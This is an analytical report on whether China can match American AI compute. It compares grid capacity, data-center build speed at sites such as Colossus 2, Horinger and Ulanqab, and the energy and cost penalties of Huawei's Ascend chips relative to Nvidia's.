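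Construction since December 2025 has mostly gone as Epoch AI expected. Epoch's *AI energy use* reports that the record for the largest single AI data center by IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. In April 2026, OpenAI's Stargate project had 0.3 GW operating in Texas and six more American sites under construction, with more than 9 GW projected by 2029. Most of that capacity has not been built yet, and the record covers only the richest builders, who have the best chance of bypassing the grid. Smaller companies may be waiting much longer.

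Epoch concluded that power problems would add "months — but not years" to American construction. For the largest companies this looks about right as of December 2026, since they can get on-site gas power in about two years, while a new plant in the ordinary queue takes five. The shortage still delays them and raises their costs. It may therefore slow the growth of American compute and narrow the gap with China a little, but it does not increase the computing power China gets from its own chips.

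### How much room China's grid has

Chinese planners keep far more generating capacity than the country uses at its busiest hour. David Fishman, a consultant who specializes in Chinese electricity, told *Fortune* in August 2025 that the national reserve margin had never fallen below 80 to 100 percent. American grids typically aim for about 15 percent.

That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the two figures almost certainly count capacity differently. China's peak demand in the summer of 2025 was about 1,500 GW, and it ended the year with 3,891 GW installed. That is a margin of about 160 percent if every plant counts at its full rating, including solar panels, which produce nothing after dark. Counted the same way, the United States has a margin of nearly 50 percent, with 1,281 GW installed and a summer peak of about 865 GW. The American target includes only dependable capacity.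 China's lead is much smaller on that basis, with Goldman's figures at 25 percent for China in 2030 and 19 percent for the United States in late 2025.

Even a large national margin didn't prevent the shortages of 2021 and 2022. In 2021 many coal plants cut output because coal had become so expensive that they lost money on every unit of electricity they sold. In August 2022 a drought reduced hydropower in Sichuan, a southwestern province that normally exports electricity. Officials there closed factories for days while the province kept sending power to the coast under existing contracts. Sichuan ran short even though other provinces had generators to spare, because its main lines were built to carry power out and its contracts were hard to change.

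China has since built many more plants and lines, but its grid has not had to serve data centers on an American scale. Ma cites a Goldman estimate that the largest American cloud companies spent about eight times as much on AI infrastructure as the four biggest Chinese ones. Data centers in China may get connected quickly partly because so few companies are asking for gigawatts at once.

### Surplus power in the west and demand in the east

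China's best land for wind and solar farms is in the north and west, in regions such as Inner Mongolia, Gansu, Qinghai and Xinjiang, but most of the country's people and industry are closer to the east coast. Planners can transmit the electricity east or locate more of its users near the wind and solar farms.

China has built dozens of ultra-high-voltage transmission lines, which run at 800 kilovolts or more for direct current and 1,000 kilovolts for alternating current. Higher voltage reduces losses because a line can carry the same power with less current, and the heat it loses is proportional to the square of the current. Raising the voltage from 500 to 800 kilovolts cuts the current by 37.5 percent and the loss by about 61 percent. The longest line runs some 3,300 kilometers from Xinjiang to Anhui, in eastern China, and can carry 12 GW, almost twice the shortfall in PJM's July auction.

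These lines take years to plan and build, and each serves a fixed route. They pay off only if they run fairly full, so operators usually send coal power along with the wind and solar.

When power lines are full and local demand is low, grid operators order wind and solar farms to reduce their output, which is called curtailment. China officially reported curtailing 4.1 percent of potential wind output and 3.2 percent of potential solar output in 2024. In the first half of 2025, the rates rose to 5.7 percent for wind and 6.6 percent for solar, as new farms were built faster than new lines. If the solar rate had held all year, the lost solar output alone would have been about 83 TWh, nearly as much as China's internet data services used in the first ten months of 2026.

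This wasted power could not have run all those data centers on its own, because solar curtailment is heaviest around midday and in sunny months, while data centers also run all night. To use the surplus, an operator needs batteries, a backup supply from the grid, or computing work that can wait until solar power is available. Inner Mongolia has an advantage because it has large coal plants as well as wind and solar farms.

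"Eastern Data, Western Compute", a national program that began in early 2022, aims to move electricity users closer to the power by directing new data centers toward inland hubs. Sending data costs far less than sending electricity. Light in an optical fiber covers 2,000 kilometers in about 10 milliseconds, a delay that hardly matters to someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer. It matters even less for training a model, since no customer is waiting. Some of the inland sites aren't very remote. The Horinger cluster in Inner Mongolia, for example, is about 400 kilometers from Beijing.

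The policy has become more ambitious this year. According to Ma, the previous five-year energy plan treated data centers as infrastructure to build efficiently, while the June 2026 plan treats computing power as a source of demand for surplus wind and solar power. The June plan promotes "green direct connection", in which a user connects directly to wind or solar farms.

Ma's map shows the largest data-center clusters in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, with more planned in Qinghai and Xinjiang. These are also the regions with the highest curtailment. The clusters around Shanghai and in Guangdong are smaller, and he thinks they mainly serve companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which also have data centers in the west.

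Eastern cities have their own reasons to push data centers inland. In 2018 Beijing banned new ones from its central districts and allowed them elsewhere in the city only if their PUE was below 1.4. Shanghai set a limit of 1.3 the following year and capped the number of new server racks. Both cities wanted to save energy and land for other uses, and adopted these limits before the current AI boom. A company that wants to build near its engineers or urban customers may therefore struggle to get permission, even though the country has plenty of electricity.

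The second premise, that the grid can deliver the power, therefore holds for most large AI projects in China, provided that they are built where the power is. This is easy for training clusters. Services that need very fast responses, such as some financial and industrial systems, have less choice of location, but they account for little of the compute that concerns AI policymakers. If a developer accepts a site in Inner Mongolia, the grid is unlikely to limit the number of chips it can run.

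## How fast each country builds AI data centers

The third premise is that China can build data centers fast, in much less than the three years Huang gave for an American project. "Fast" can mean going quickly from groundbreaking to operation, opening many gigawatts of data centers per year, or installing a lot of compute per year. A country can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

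Data centers with similar amounts of power can have very different amounts of compute. Alibaba's data center at Zhangbei, northwest of Beijing, and Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, each have about 170 MW of IT power. Horinger has an estimated 81,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates that Zhangbei has only 32,000 because it uses the H20, the weak chip that Nvidia could sell to China before the rules changed.

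### Build times at the largest American sites

Typical construction times support Huang's general point. Caixin Global's *How a windswept city in north China became an AI powerhouse* (2026) reports 12 to 24 months in the United States and 6 to 12 months in China. It also describes a prefabricated AI data center in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, that takes 100 days to deliver.

But the largest American AI sites have been built faster than the typical schedule. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, took 122 days to install 100,000 H100s in a former appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee. By February 2025 it had doubled the compute at the site, which it called Colossus 1.

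Colossus 2, also in Memphis, is much bigger. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first land clearing, next to an existing building, to February 28, 2025. Less than eight months later, by October 19, the site had 239 MW of IT power running. It reached 946 MW in June 2026. By late November it had 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100e, which made it the largest AI data center that Epoch AI tracks.

Observers disagree about when even this closely watched site opened. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites a report by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that 200 MW was running six months after xAI bought the warehouse in March 2025. Satellite images from that September show enough cooling for 200 MW, but also gas turbines that were not fully connected, so Epoch chose the October date.

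Two other American campuses have grown almost as quickly since they opened. Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, grew from about 300,000 H100e in June 2025 to 818,000 in October 2026. Oracle's site for OpenAI at Abilene, Texas, grew from about 130,000 in September 2025 to 1,019,000 in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*.

Epoch AI finds that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. The record for IT power has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year. The difference, a gain of roughly 1.4-fold a year, comes mostly from newer chips that do more work per watt rather than from construction. A country that builds just as fast but cannot buy those chips would therefore fall behind on compute.

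Very rich companies are rushing to complete these projects, and xAI saved time by using existing buildings and its own gas turbines. An ordinary American developer who waits for a grid connection may well need the three years Huang mentioned. But a few giant sites hold much of the compute that matters for training the most capable models, so their schedules are the right ones to compare with those of China's largest projects.

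### Local opposition in the United States

American data-center builders face local opposition that Chinese builders mostly don't. US local governments have passed more than 300 temporary or permanent bans since 2023, the vast majority of them in 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*). By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). New York has started the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the very largest kind. Earlier in the year, Maine came within one House vote of adopting a statewide ban.

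Estimates of how much opposition has held up data centers vary widely. The research group Data Center Watch tracks this opposition, and its *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion that opponents blocked or delayed between January and March. The group counted 45 projects worth $68 billion from April through June, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). But Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* estimates that local bans have held up 2.3 GW of capacity, compared with the 38 GW that developers expect to open in 2027.

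The counts probably measure different things. A project can be canceled without a formal ban, because of a lawsuit, a zoning vote or opposition at a public meeting. Many of the projects that Data Center Watch lists may also have been early proposals. And a town can ban data centers when nobody has proposed one. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) notes that governments increasingly adopt restrictions before developers apply. If so, the restrictions will mostly affect sites that would have opened near the end of the decade, since the biggest campuses of 2026 and 2027 already have their land and permits.

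### How much compute Huawei has at Horinger

Chinese companies disclose less about their data centers than American ones, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) combines satellite images with estimates of chip sales to study one of China's largest AI sites.

Cottier and Bye first judged which buildings contain AI chips. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, but those in the northern zone have few cooling towers. Modern AI servers tend to draw more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, so a hall full of them needs dense cooling. They therefore excluded the northern zone, which left four buildings that appeared finished.

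Next they estimated the IT power of those buildings from the cooling units on their roofs. Almost all the electricity that a chip draws turns into heat, which the cooling equipment has to remove, so the type, size and number of units indicate how much IT power a building can support. The estimate for the four buildings together was 286 MW. The method is imprecise because a unit removes more heat when its fans spin faster. Epoch AI warns that the true cooling capacity could be up to twice or as little as half the estimate, although the model's estimates were almost exactly right in the two cases where Epoch knew the true figure.

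A data center doesn't necessarily use all the power it can support. Operators in the Horinger area have filled about 76 percent of their server racks, the cabinets that hold the computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies this share to the campus and estimates that its four buildings would use about 216 MW. Three of them were running by August 2026, using about 170 MW. The evidence that they were running included water vapor above a cooling tower, cars parked outside, and the colored "ghosts" that moving fan blades leave in satellite images. Epoch expects the last building to start up in December.

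Satellite images can't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months before the building opened. By this method, they estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. They counted each 910C as 0.76 H100e, based on Huawei's disclosures, for a total of 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. If the 910C performs only 60 percent as well as an H100, as DeepSeek's researchers found, the central estimate falls to about 64,000.

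Epoch's compute estimates depend heavily on which chips it assumes a campus uses. On November 6, Epoch revised its assumption about which chips Huawei had installed at another campus, in the eastern city of Wuhu. Its estimate of the site's compute fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while its power estimate changed by only 2 MW.

Horinger is still far smaller than the leading American sites under any of these assumptions. Cottier and Bye estimate that it has 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity, and that share has since fallen to about 5.5 percent because Colossus 2 has grown. Even the top of their interval is less than a tenth of Colossus 2. Horinger has about 14 percent of Colossus 2's IT power, so buildings and electricity account for only part of the gap. The rest comes from Horinger's chips, which need more watts for the same work.

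Construction at Horinger was also slow. Crews began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building started up 20 months later, in June 2025, with 42 MW. Epoch expects the campus to reach 351 MW and 141,000 H100e in early 2028. In its mid-2026 projections, the largest American site reaches 3.7 million H100e by then.

### Planned and operating capacity in Ulanqab

Caixin Global ranks Ulanqab, a city about 350 kilometers northwest of Beijing, as China's largest base for AI computing. Electricity there costs 0.30 to 0.35 yuan (about 4 to 5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, and the cold, dry air provides much of the cooling. According to *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging as a computing hub* (Zhang, 2026), companies had signed up for 109 computing projects there by October 2026, with planned investment of more than 700 billion yuan (roughly $100 billion). Nearly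 30,000 construction workers were building 22 of them.

Announcements about Ulanqab often quote a site's planned size. On August 6, 2026, the energy company Envision opened its Galaxy campus there, with a planned capacity of 2 GW and room for a million AI processors, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). A company photo caption called it the world's largest single AI computing facility. Epoch's November estimate is 118 MW in operation, about 6 percent of the planned power, and 48,000 H100e. DeepSeek reportedly plans another gigawatt nearby.

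The Chinese data center company VNET has the largest operating site that Epoch has identified in the city, possibly for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that the site has 221 MW and 123,000 H100e, 1.5 times as much compute as Horinger. VNET started clearing land in March 2024 and opened its first building about 15 months later. Envision planned to start construction in April 2025, according to Data Center Map's *Envision Galaxy Campus*, so its site would have taken about 16 months to reach its official opening.

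| Site | First operation | Operating IT power (MW) | Operating compute (H100e) | Planned or projected power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | October 2025 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,531 in 2027 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | June 2025 | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1,925 in 2028 |
| Abilene, Texas | September 2025 | 824 | 1,019,000 | 824 (complete) |
| VNET, Ulanqab | July 2025 | 221 | 123,000 | 700 in 2027 |
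| Huawei, Horinger | June 2025 | 170 | 81,000 | 351 in 2028 |
| Envision, Ulanqab | August 2026 | 118 | 48,000 | 2,000 (company's plan) |

(All the operating figures are Epoch's estimates. About 80 percent of its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.)

Epoch could be missing large Chinese sites, but electricity use provides a check that doesn't depend on satellites. Ulanqab's computing industry used 4.3 TWh in 2025 and will use an estimated 9 TWh in 2026, according to People's Daily's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026). That would raise the average draw of the city's data centers by about 540 MW, from 490 MW to 1,030 MW, including cooling and ordinary cloud services. Colossus 2 added about 1,000 MW of IT capacity in 13 months. Data centers typically use 60 to 80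 percent of their capacity, or 600 to 800 MW in this case, so this one site probably added more load than all of Ulanqab.

Official compute figures show a similar pattern. Inner Mongolia, which includes both Ulanqab and Horinger, had 126,000 petaflops in July 2025 (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second), the most of any Chinese region, according to China Daily (2025). By August 2026 it had 363,000, nearly three times as much. If officials measure at the precision common in training, one petaflop is about one H100e, and the region added some 240,000 H100e in 13 months. This growth is rapid, but Colossus 2 added about 1.2 million H100e in a similar period.

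### Underused halls in western China

Many other Chinese data centers have space to spare, mainly because of "Eastern Data, Western Compute", a program to move data centers inland that designated eight regional hubs and ten clusters. An earlier plan, for 2021 to 2023, had already set a target of filling 60 percent of server racks.

Several Chinese data-center clusters have many unused racks. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) cites a Beijing telecommunications association's May 2025 finding that operators were using only 34 to 41 percent of the racks in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters, all in the southwest or northwest. *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, an August 2026 article in The Strategist, an Australian think tank's publication, puts utilization at some western sites as low as 20 to 30 percent. Utilization is higher at the sites nearer Beijing. Ulanqab had 460,000 of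 its 720,000 racks (64 percent) in operation in October 2026, and Horinger's utilization is 76 percent. In all these figures, a rack can count as used even if it only stores files or its chips are idle most of the day.

Local governments helped cause the glut. Officials wanted investment and growth, so they offered data centers subsidies, tax breaks and cheap rent, often with little idea of who would use them. Shaanxi province built 22 large data centers even though the national program had not chosen it as a hub. President Xi Jinping eventually complained at a Communist Party meeting, asking whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

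According to Hanso, struggling property investors also speculated on data centers, and some local officials exploited the system to collect subsidies. Both groups could gain from a finished building even if it never had a customer. Zhongwei now rewards builders only after they have found clients and installed the equipment.

Distance from customers, most of whom are in the east, was another problem. A private one-gigabit-per-second data line costs about 160,000 yuan (roughly $24,000) a month, which can be 75 percent of the total cost of a computing task. Some lines also take long detours. Data from Qingyang travels west to Lanzhou and then back southeast to Xi'an before heading for the coast. These costs matter less for training a large model than for services that constantly exchange data with users.

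Many halls also had the wrong equipment. Some contained only general-purpose processors, which are far too slow for AI work. Software written for one site often wouldn't run at another. Operators ended up renting out racks for storage, which Chinese analysts jokingly called "Eastern Data, Western Storage".

The wrong equipment also weakens Huang's point to Patel that China has empty data centers with power already connected. An operator can't put AI servers in a hall designed for storage without refitting it, because its wiring and cooling may support only a tenth of the power that an AI rack needs. Refitting may still be quicker than building a new data center. But most of the idle racks in Guizhou or Gansu are probably not spare AI capacity. They don't prove that China lacks chips either, since weak demand and bad planning would have left them empty even if chips were plentiful.

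### How much each country spends

American companies spend far more on AI infrastructure than Chinese companies do. Goldman Sachs estimates an eightfold gap, but only among the largest cloud companies in each country. The estimate leaves out builders such as SpaceXAI and China's state-owned telephone companies, which are among the main investors in the country's western hubs.

In July China's planning agency cited estimates that the country's computing network would attract 4 trillion yuan ($593 billion) of direct investment between 2026 and 2030, an average of about $119 billion a year. By comparison, Epoch's estimates of the capital cost of three American campuses add up to $106 billion: $39.3 billion for New Carlisle, $35.8 billion for Colossus 2 at its June size, and $31.2 billion for Abilene.

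China may be able to build more for the same money, since labor, land and electrical equipment cost less there. Epoch's cost estimates don't show whether it does, because they come to about $38 million per megawatt at both Chinese and American sites. Low Chinese spending may reflect a shortage of chips rather than slow building. Chips are the most expensive part of an AI data center, so companies that can't get enough of them will spend less, however quickly they can build.

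### Whether buildings or chips set the pace

China's largest AI sites are smaller than America's and took longer to start up. Either Chinese companies build large AI campuses more slowly than Huang believes, or they build only as fast as chips arrive. If construction were the limit, chips would pile up in warehouses and every new hall would fill as soon as it was ready. A chip shortage would instead leave finished halls short of equipment and chip sellers with more orders than they could meet.

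Building 4 at Horinger was structurally complete in February 2025, except for several cooling towers. Crews had mostly finished the paving and landscaping around it by June, but it did not start up until May 2026. Epoch normally allows three to five months to fit out a finished building, and this one took almost 15. A shortage of cooling towers could explain the delay, but a shortage of chips seems more likely. Cooling towers are ordinary industrial equipment, and Huawei would be unlikely to leave tens of thousands of AI chips uninstalled for a year.

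VNET's site in Ulanqab shows a similar slowdown. The first five buildings each took roughly a year from land clearing to operation. The next four, on land cleared in late 2024, are on track to take about two years. VNET evidently knew how to build faster, so it may have slowed down because its tenant had no chips to install. With 22 projects under way nearby, it may also have struggled to hire crews.

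Huawei's sales plans give more direct evidence that its Chinese customers have somewhere to install chips. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because demand in China exceeded its supply. If those customers had nowhere to install chips, Huawei would be more likely to look for buyers abroad.

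Huawei has also sold too few chips to make a shortage of buildings likely. Epoch estimates that it had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. At Horinger's ratio of power to chips, all of them would fit into about 1.4 GW of data centers. Colossus 2 alone nearly reached that size in 21 months. Given how fast China builds power plants, it could very likely have built 1.4 GW of suitable halls over the years in which Huawei sold those chips. But all the chips together would provide only about 690,000 H100e, less than half of the compute at Colossus 2. Huawei's total output of compute is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026).

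Some chips, however, may be waiting for buildings or customers. The Strategist mentions speculative stockpiling of semiconductors but gives no quantities. Epoch's estimates for Horinger, Wuhu and VNET's site account for only about a third of the 910Cs sold. The others could be in smaller data centers that Epoch has not examined, or in storage. Epoch's chip counts don't show which, because they are based on the assumption that companies install chips about four months after buying them.

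Wang Chaoyang, a manager at Alibaba Cloud, told Caixin that the main bottleneck had moved from processors to storage and then to power supply. He was explaining why companies choose Ulanqab, where power is plentiful, so he was more likely describing a shortage of good sites near the coast than a national shortage. But Alibaba ran out of space in Ulanqab after demand surged in late 2023, which suggests that a lack of buildings can temporarily limit an individual company.

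A large delivery of foreign chips would be the clearest test of whether slow construction limits China's AI compute. McGuire estimated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, and would let it build some of the largest AI data centers in the world. If Chinese companies had received those chips and installed them within months, it would be hard to argue that construction was the limit. That test has not taken place because Nvidia has stopped shipping the licensed chips.

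For now, the building waiting for chips at Horinger and Huawei's unfilled orders suggest that chips are the more likely limit on China's compute. If so, the third premise is true only in the narrow sense that China can build data centers at least as fast as it can fill them, and building faster would not give it more compute. Construction speed would matter if China obtained many more chips, because its companies could probably house them within a year or two, even if the chips were weak and needed far more space and power for the same work.

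## What weaker chips cost in energy and money

The fourth premise is that the only drawbacks of weaker chips are higher energy use and higher costs. Huawei's main AI system of 2025 needed about 2.3 times as much power as Nvidia's for the same rated output. But electricity is a small part of what AI computing costs, so cheap power offsets little of the extra expense.

### Why weaker chips use more energy

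Engineers often invert performance per watt and quote watts per teraflop, where a teraflop is 10^12 operations per second. A lower figure means a more efficient chip.

Much of a chip's energy goes into switching transistors. Each switch charges or drains a tiny capacitance (the ability to hold electric charge), which takes energy proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage. A newer manufacturing process makes transistors smaller and packs them closer together, which lowers the capacitance and often allows a lower voltage. Cutting the voltage by 10 percent saves 19 percent of the switching energy. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, according to Epoch AI. The process the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million.

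Extra chips also need extra equipment. Epoch AI estimates that the servers in Nvidia's GB200 systems draw 1.53 watts for every watt that the AI chips draw. Network switches and other equipment raise the total by 14 percent, and cooling and losses add another 40 percent at peak. Combining these increases, the site draws 2.44 watts for every watt that the chips draw.

The links between chips also use energy. Copper cables need little power over a meter or two, but the signal fades over longer distances. Huawei's system fills 16 racks, so it uses 6,912 optical transceivers, small modules that turn electrical signals into light and back. If each draws 5 watts, they use about 35 kilowatts, or 6 percent of the system's power. Nvidia announced a similar machine with 256 H100s in 2022 but never put it into production. It was too expensive, used too much power and was too unreliable, according to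 *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Dylan Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 against Nvidia's GB200 NVL72

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of its Ascend 910C chips. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a single rack of 72 chips from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. SemiAnalysis compared the two systems in April 2025, and the Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reproduces the original figures.

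| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Rated output at 16-bit precision (petaflops) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Power, including networking (kW) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |
| Watts per teraflop | 1.87 | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| Watts per terabyte per second of memory bandwidth | 455 | 252 | 1.8 |
| Kilowatts per terabyte of memory | 11.4 | 10.5 | 1.1 |

Huawei's system has higher output than Nvidia's but draws almost four times as much power. Dividing the power ratio by the output ratio gives the energy penalty of 2.3. Each Ascend chip accounts for about 1.5 kW of its system's power, compared with 2 kW for each Nvidia chip, but does less than a third as much work.

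Other sources put the penalty at 2.5 or 2.6, apparently because SemiAnalysis changed its estimate. The article by Patel and colleagues now gives 4.1 times the power and a penalty of 2.5. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* uses 599,821 watts for the CloudMatrix, which produces exactly those ratios. The subtitle of the Patel article gives 2.6, which would require the CloudMatrix to draw about 627,000 watts. If the 910C achieves only 60 percent of an H100's performance, as DeepSeek's researchers found, rather than the 76 percent its rating implies, even the original penalty rises to about 2.9.

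The penalty also depends on the task. Much of the work of running a finished model is reading numbers from memory, where Huawei's penalty is 1.8 instead of 2.3. The penalty is larger for the many models that still work well when they store each number in four bits instead of 16, because the Nvidia rack can calculate directly in that format. Its data sheet lists 1,440 petaflops at four bits, according to heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips*. Half of that depends on a feature that skips zeros, which developers seldom use, but the other half is still four times the rack's 16-bit output. The 910C has no four-bit mode, and at eight bits it runs only about twice as fast as at 16. Huawei's penalty for a model that tolerates four-bit arithmetic is therefore between four and five.

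Huawei's 2.3-fold energy penalty puts it two or three years behind Nvidia in energy efficiency. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) finds that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips has doubled every 1.43 years, while their power draw has taken 15 years to double. Performance per watt has therefore doubled about every 1.6 years, so a 2.3-fold improvement takes about 1.9 years. Whole systems improve more slowly, by 1.34-fold a year according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and nearly all of that gain comes from newer chips. At that rate, the gap is 2.8 years.

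### The penalty at whole sites

Data centers contain more than AI chips, so the penalty for a whole site may differ from the penalty for the chips alone. Dividing a site's IT power by its compute gives the power it needs per H100e.

| Site | Chips | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100e) | IT power per H100e (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | Nvidia Blackwell | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia Blackwell | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 0.84 |
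| New Carlisle | Amazon's own | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.27 |
| Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910C and 910B | 170 | 81,000 | 2.10 |
| Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 170 | 32,000 | 5.31 |

Horinger needs 2.5 times as much power per H100e as Colossus 2. This fits SemiAnalysis's figures, but it is weaker confirmation than it looks because Epoch AI derived Horinger's chip count from its power, so the result already assumes the chips' known power use. The figure for Colossus 2 is firmer. According to Epoch AI, its owner described a first cluster of about 110,000 processors and 210 MW in a filing for investors. That is 1.9 kW per processor, close to SemiAnalysis's estimate of 2 kW for the NVL72.

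The table also shows that American sites differ in how much power they need per H100e. Amazon's chips need about 50 percent more than Nvidia's Blackwells, yet Amazon has built one of the world's largest AI data centers with its own chips.

Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that 7-nanometer chips are roughly as good as Nvidia's Hopper generation. They are somewhat less energy-efficient, however. Colossus 1 needed about 300 MW in March 2025, when it had the computing power of roughly 200,000 H100s, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. That is 1.5 kW per H100 equivalent, about 30 percent less than Horinger needs.

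### The penalty in newer systems

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, does less arithmetic per watt than the CloudMatrix. Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* lists a cabinet of 64 Ascend 950DT chips that delivers 31.1 petaflops at 16 bits and uses about 100 kW. That is 3.2 watts per teraflop, four times the NVL72's figure. Both cabinet numbers are Huawei's own, and if 100 kW is the cabinet's limit rather than its usual draw, the true watts per teraflop are lower. But counting the networking cabinets would raise them. A full system has 32 networking cabinets and 128 compute cabinets, according to Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure*.

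A plausible explanation for the decline is that Huawei shrank the two pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic in each chip, from about 665 to 400 square millimeters apiece. Epoch AI thinks it did so because SMIC's process leaves more defects, and a smaller piece is less likely to contain one. Each 950DT therefore has less than two-thirds of the 910C's 16-bit output. Its memory is faster, however, and the new cabinet uses about 390 watts per terabyte per second of memory bandwidth, compared with 455 for the CloudMatrix. The 950DT also supports four-bit arithmetic, which the 910C lacks. Huawei seems to have designed the 950DT mainly for running models, where fast memory matters more than arithmetic.

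Epoch AI expects a building full of these chips to open at Horinger in early 2028. It would add 135 MW of IT power but only 37,000 H100e. That is about 3.6 kW per H100e, more than four times what Colossus 2 needs per H100e today.

Nvidia's chips are meanwhile becoming more efficient. The company claims that Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt, based on tests by the cloud company CoreWeave on a pre-production rack. According to *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026), that figure applies when each user receives 300 tokens (word fragments) per second, a speed that the best Blackwell rack can barely reach. At 200 tokens per second, Rubin's advantage is about fourfold. At 100 or fewer, which covers most ordinary use, it is close to twofold. Nvidia also advertises a tenfold gain, but that compares Rubin with a Blackwell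 rack running software from 2025.

If the twofold gain is typical, an Atlas 950 will need about eight times as much power as a Rubin system to do the same work. With the 5.4-fold gain, it would need more than 20 times as much. The lower estimate is a better guide to the power needed to run most models, but neither directly measures the power needed for training.

China could still supply enough electricity at the higher rate. With a PUE of 1.25, a chip that needs 3.6 kW of IT power per H100e draws 4.5 kW per H100e from the grid. On the cautious reading of Goldman's figures, China would have 140 GW for new data centers, enough to run 31 million H100e at that rate. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100e in 2026, which would need about 4 GW even if every chip were as inefficient as the 950DT. Huawei's chips would have to use many times more power per H100e before electricity limited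 what China could do with them. Patel and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2025, writing that China has "No Power Constraints, just Silicon Constraints".

### Electricity's share of the cost

Epoch AI estimates that Horinger's operating buildings and equipment cost $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100e. Each H100e there needs 2.1 kW of IT power. With a PUE of 1.25, it uses about 23,000 kWh a year at full load, which costs $1,150 at 5 cents per kWh. The real bill is probably lower, since data centers rarely run at full load.

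Spread over a five-year equipment life, the purchase cost is $15,800 a year, almost 14 times the electricity bill. If a local government gave Horinger free power, the yearly cost of an H100e would fall by only 7 percent. Electricity would have to cost 69 cents per kWh to match the yearly purchase cost.

The $79,000 may be too high. Epoch's estimates come to about the same cost per megawatt in both countries, so the figure for Horinger does not reflect what Huawei's chips sell for. ChinaTalk instead assumes a price of $8 million per CloudMatrix and construction costs of $6 million per megawatt in China, compared with $10 million in the United States. On those assumptions, a 400 MW site with 520 CloudMatrix systems would cost about $6.6 billion, or $43,000 per H100e at Epoch's rating of 0.76 H100e per chip.

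| Cost per H100e | Horinger, Epoch's estimate | Chinese site, ChinaTalk's prices | Colossus 2, Epoch's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and equipment | $79,000 | $43,000 | $32,000 |
| The same, per year over five years | $15,800 | $8,600 | $6,400 |
| Electricity per year at full load | $1,150 | $1,150 | $770 |
| Electricity as a share of the two | 7% | 12% | 11% |

(Electricity costs 5 cents per kWh in the Chinese columns and 8.34 cents, a typical American industrial price, in the last. All three assume a PUE of 1.25. The table leaves out staff, maintenance, taxes and interest.)

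The simplifying assumptions of full load and a five-year life tend to raise electricity's share. ChinaTalk assumes that the site uses 60 percent of its power and replaces its chips after three years. It puts the electricity bill for those three years at about $350 million, or 5 percent of the total. Epoch AI models a typical 1 GW American site in more detail, including interest, and estimates that it costs $8.5 billion a year. Its assumptions about price and usage imply an annual electricity bill of about $590 million, or 7 percent of that cost. The share falls below 5 percent if the equipment lasts three years and rises above 8 percent if it lasts seven.

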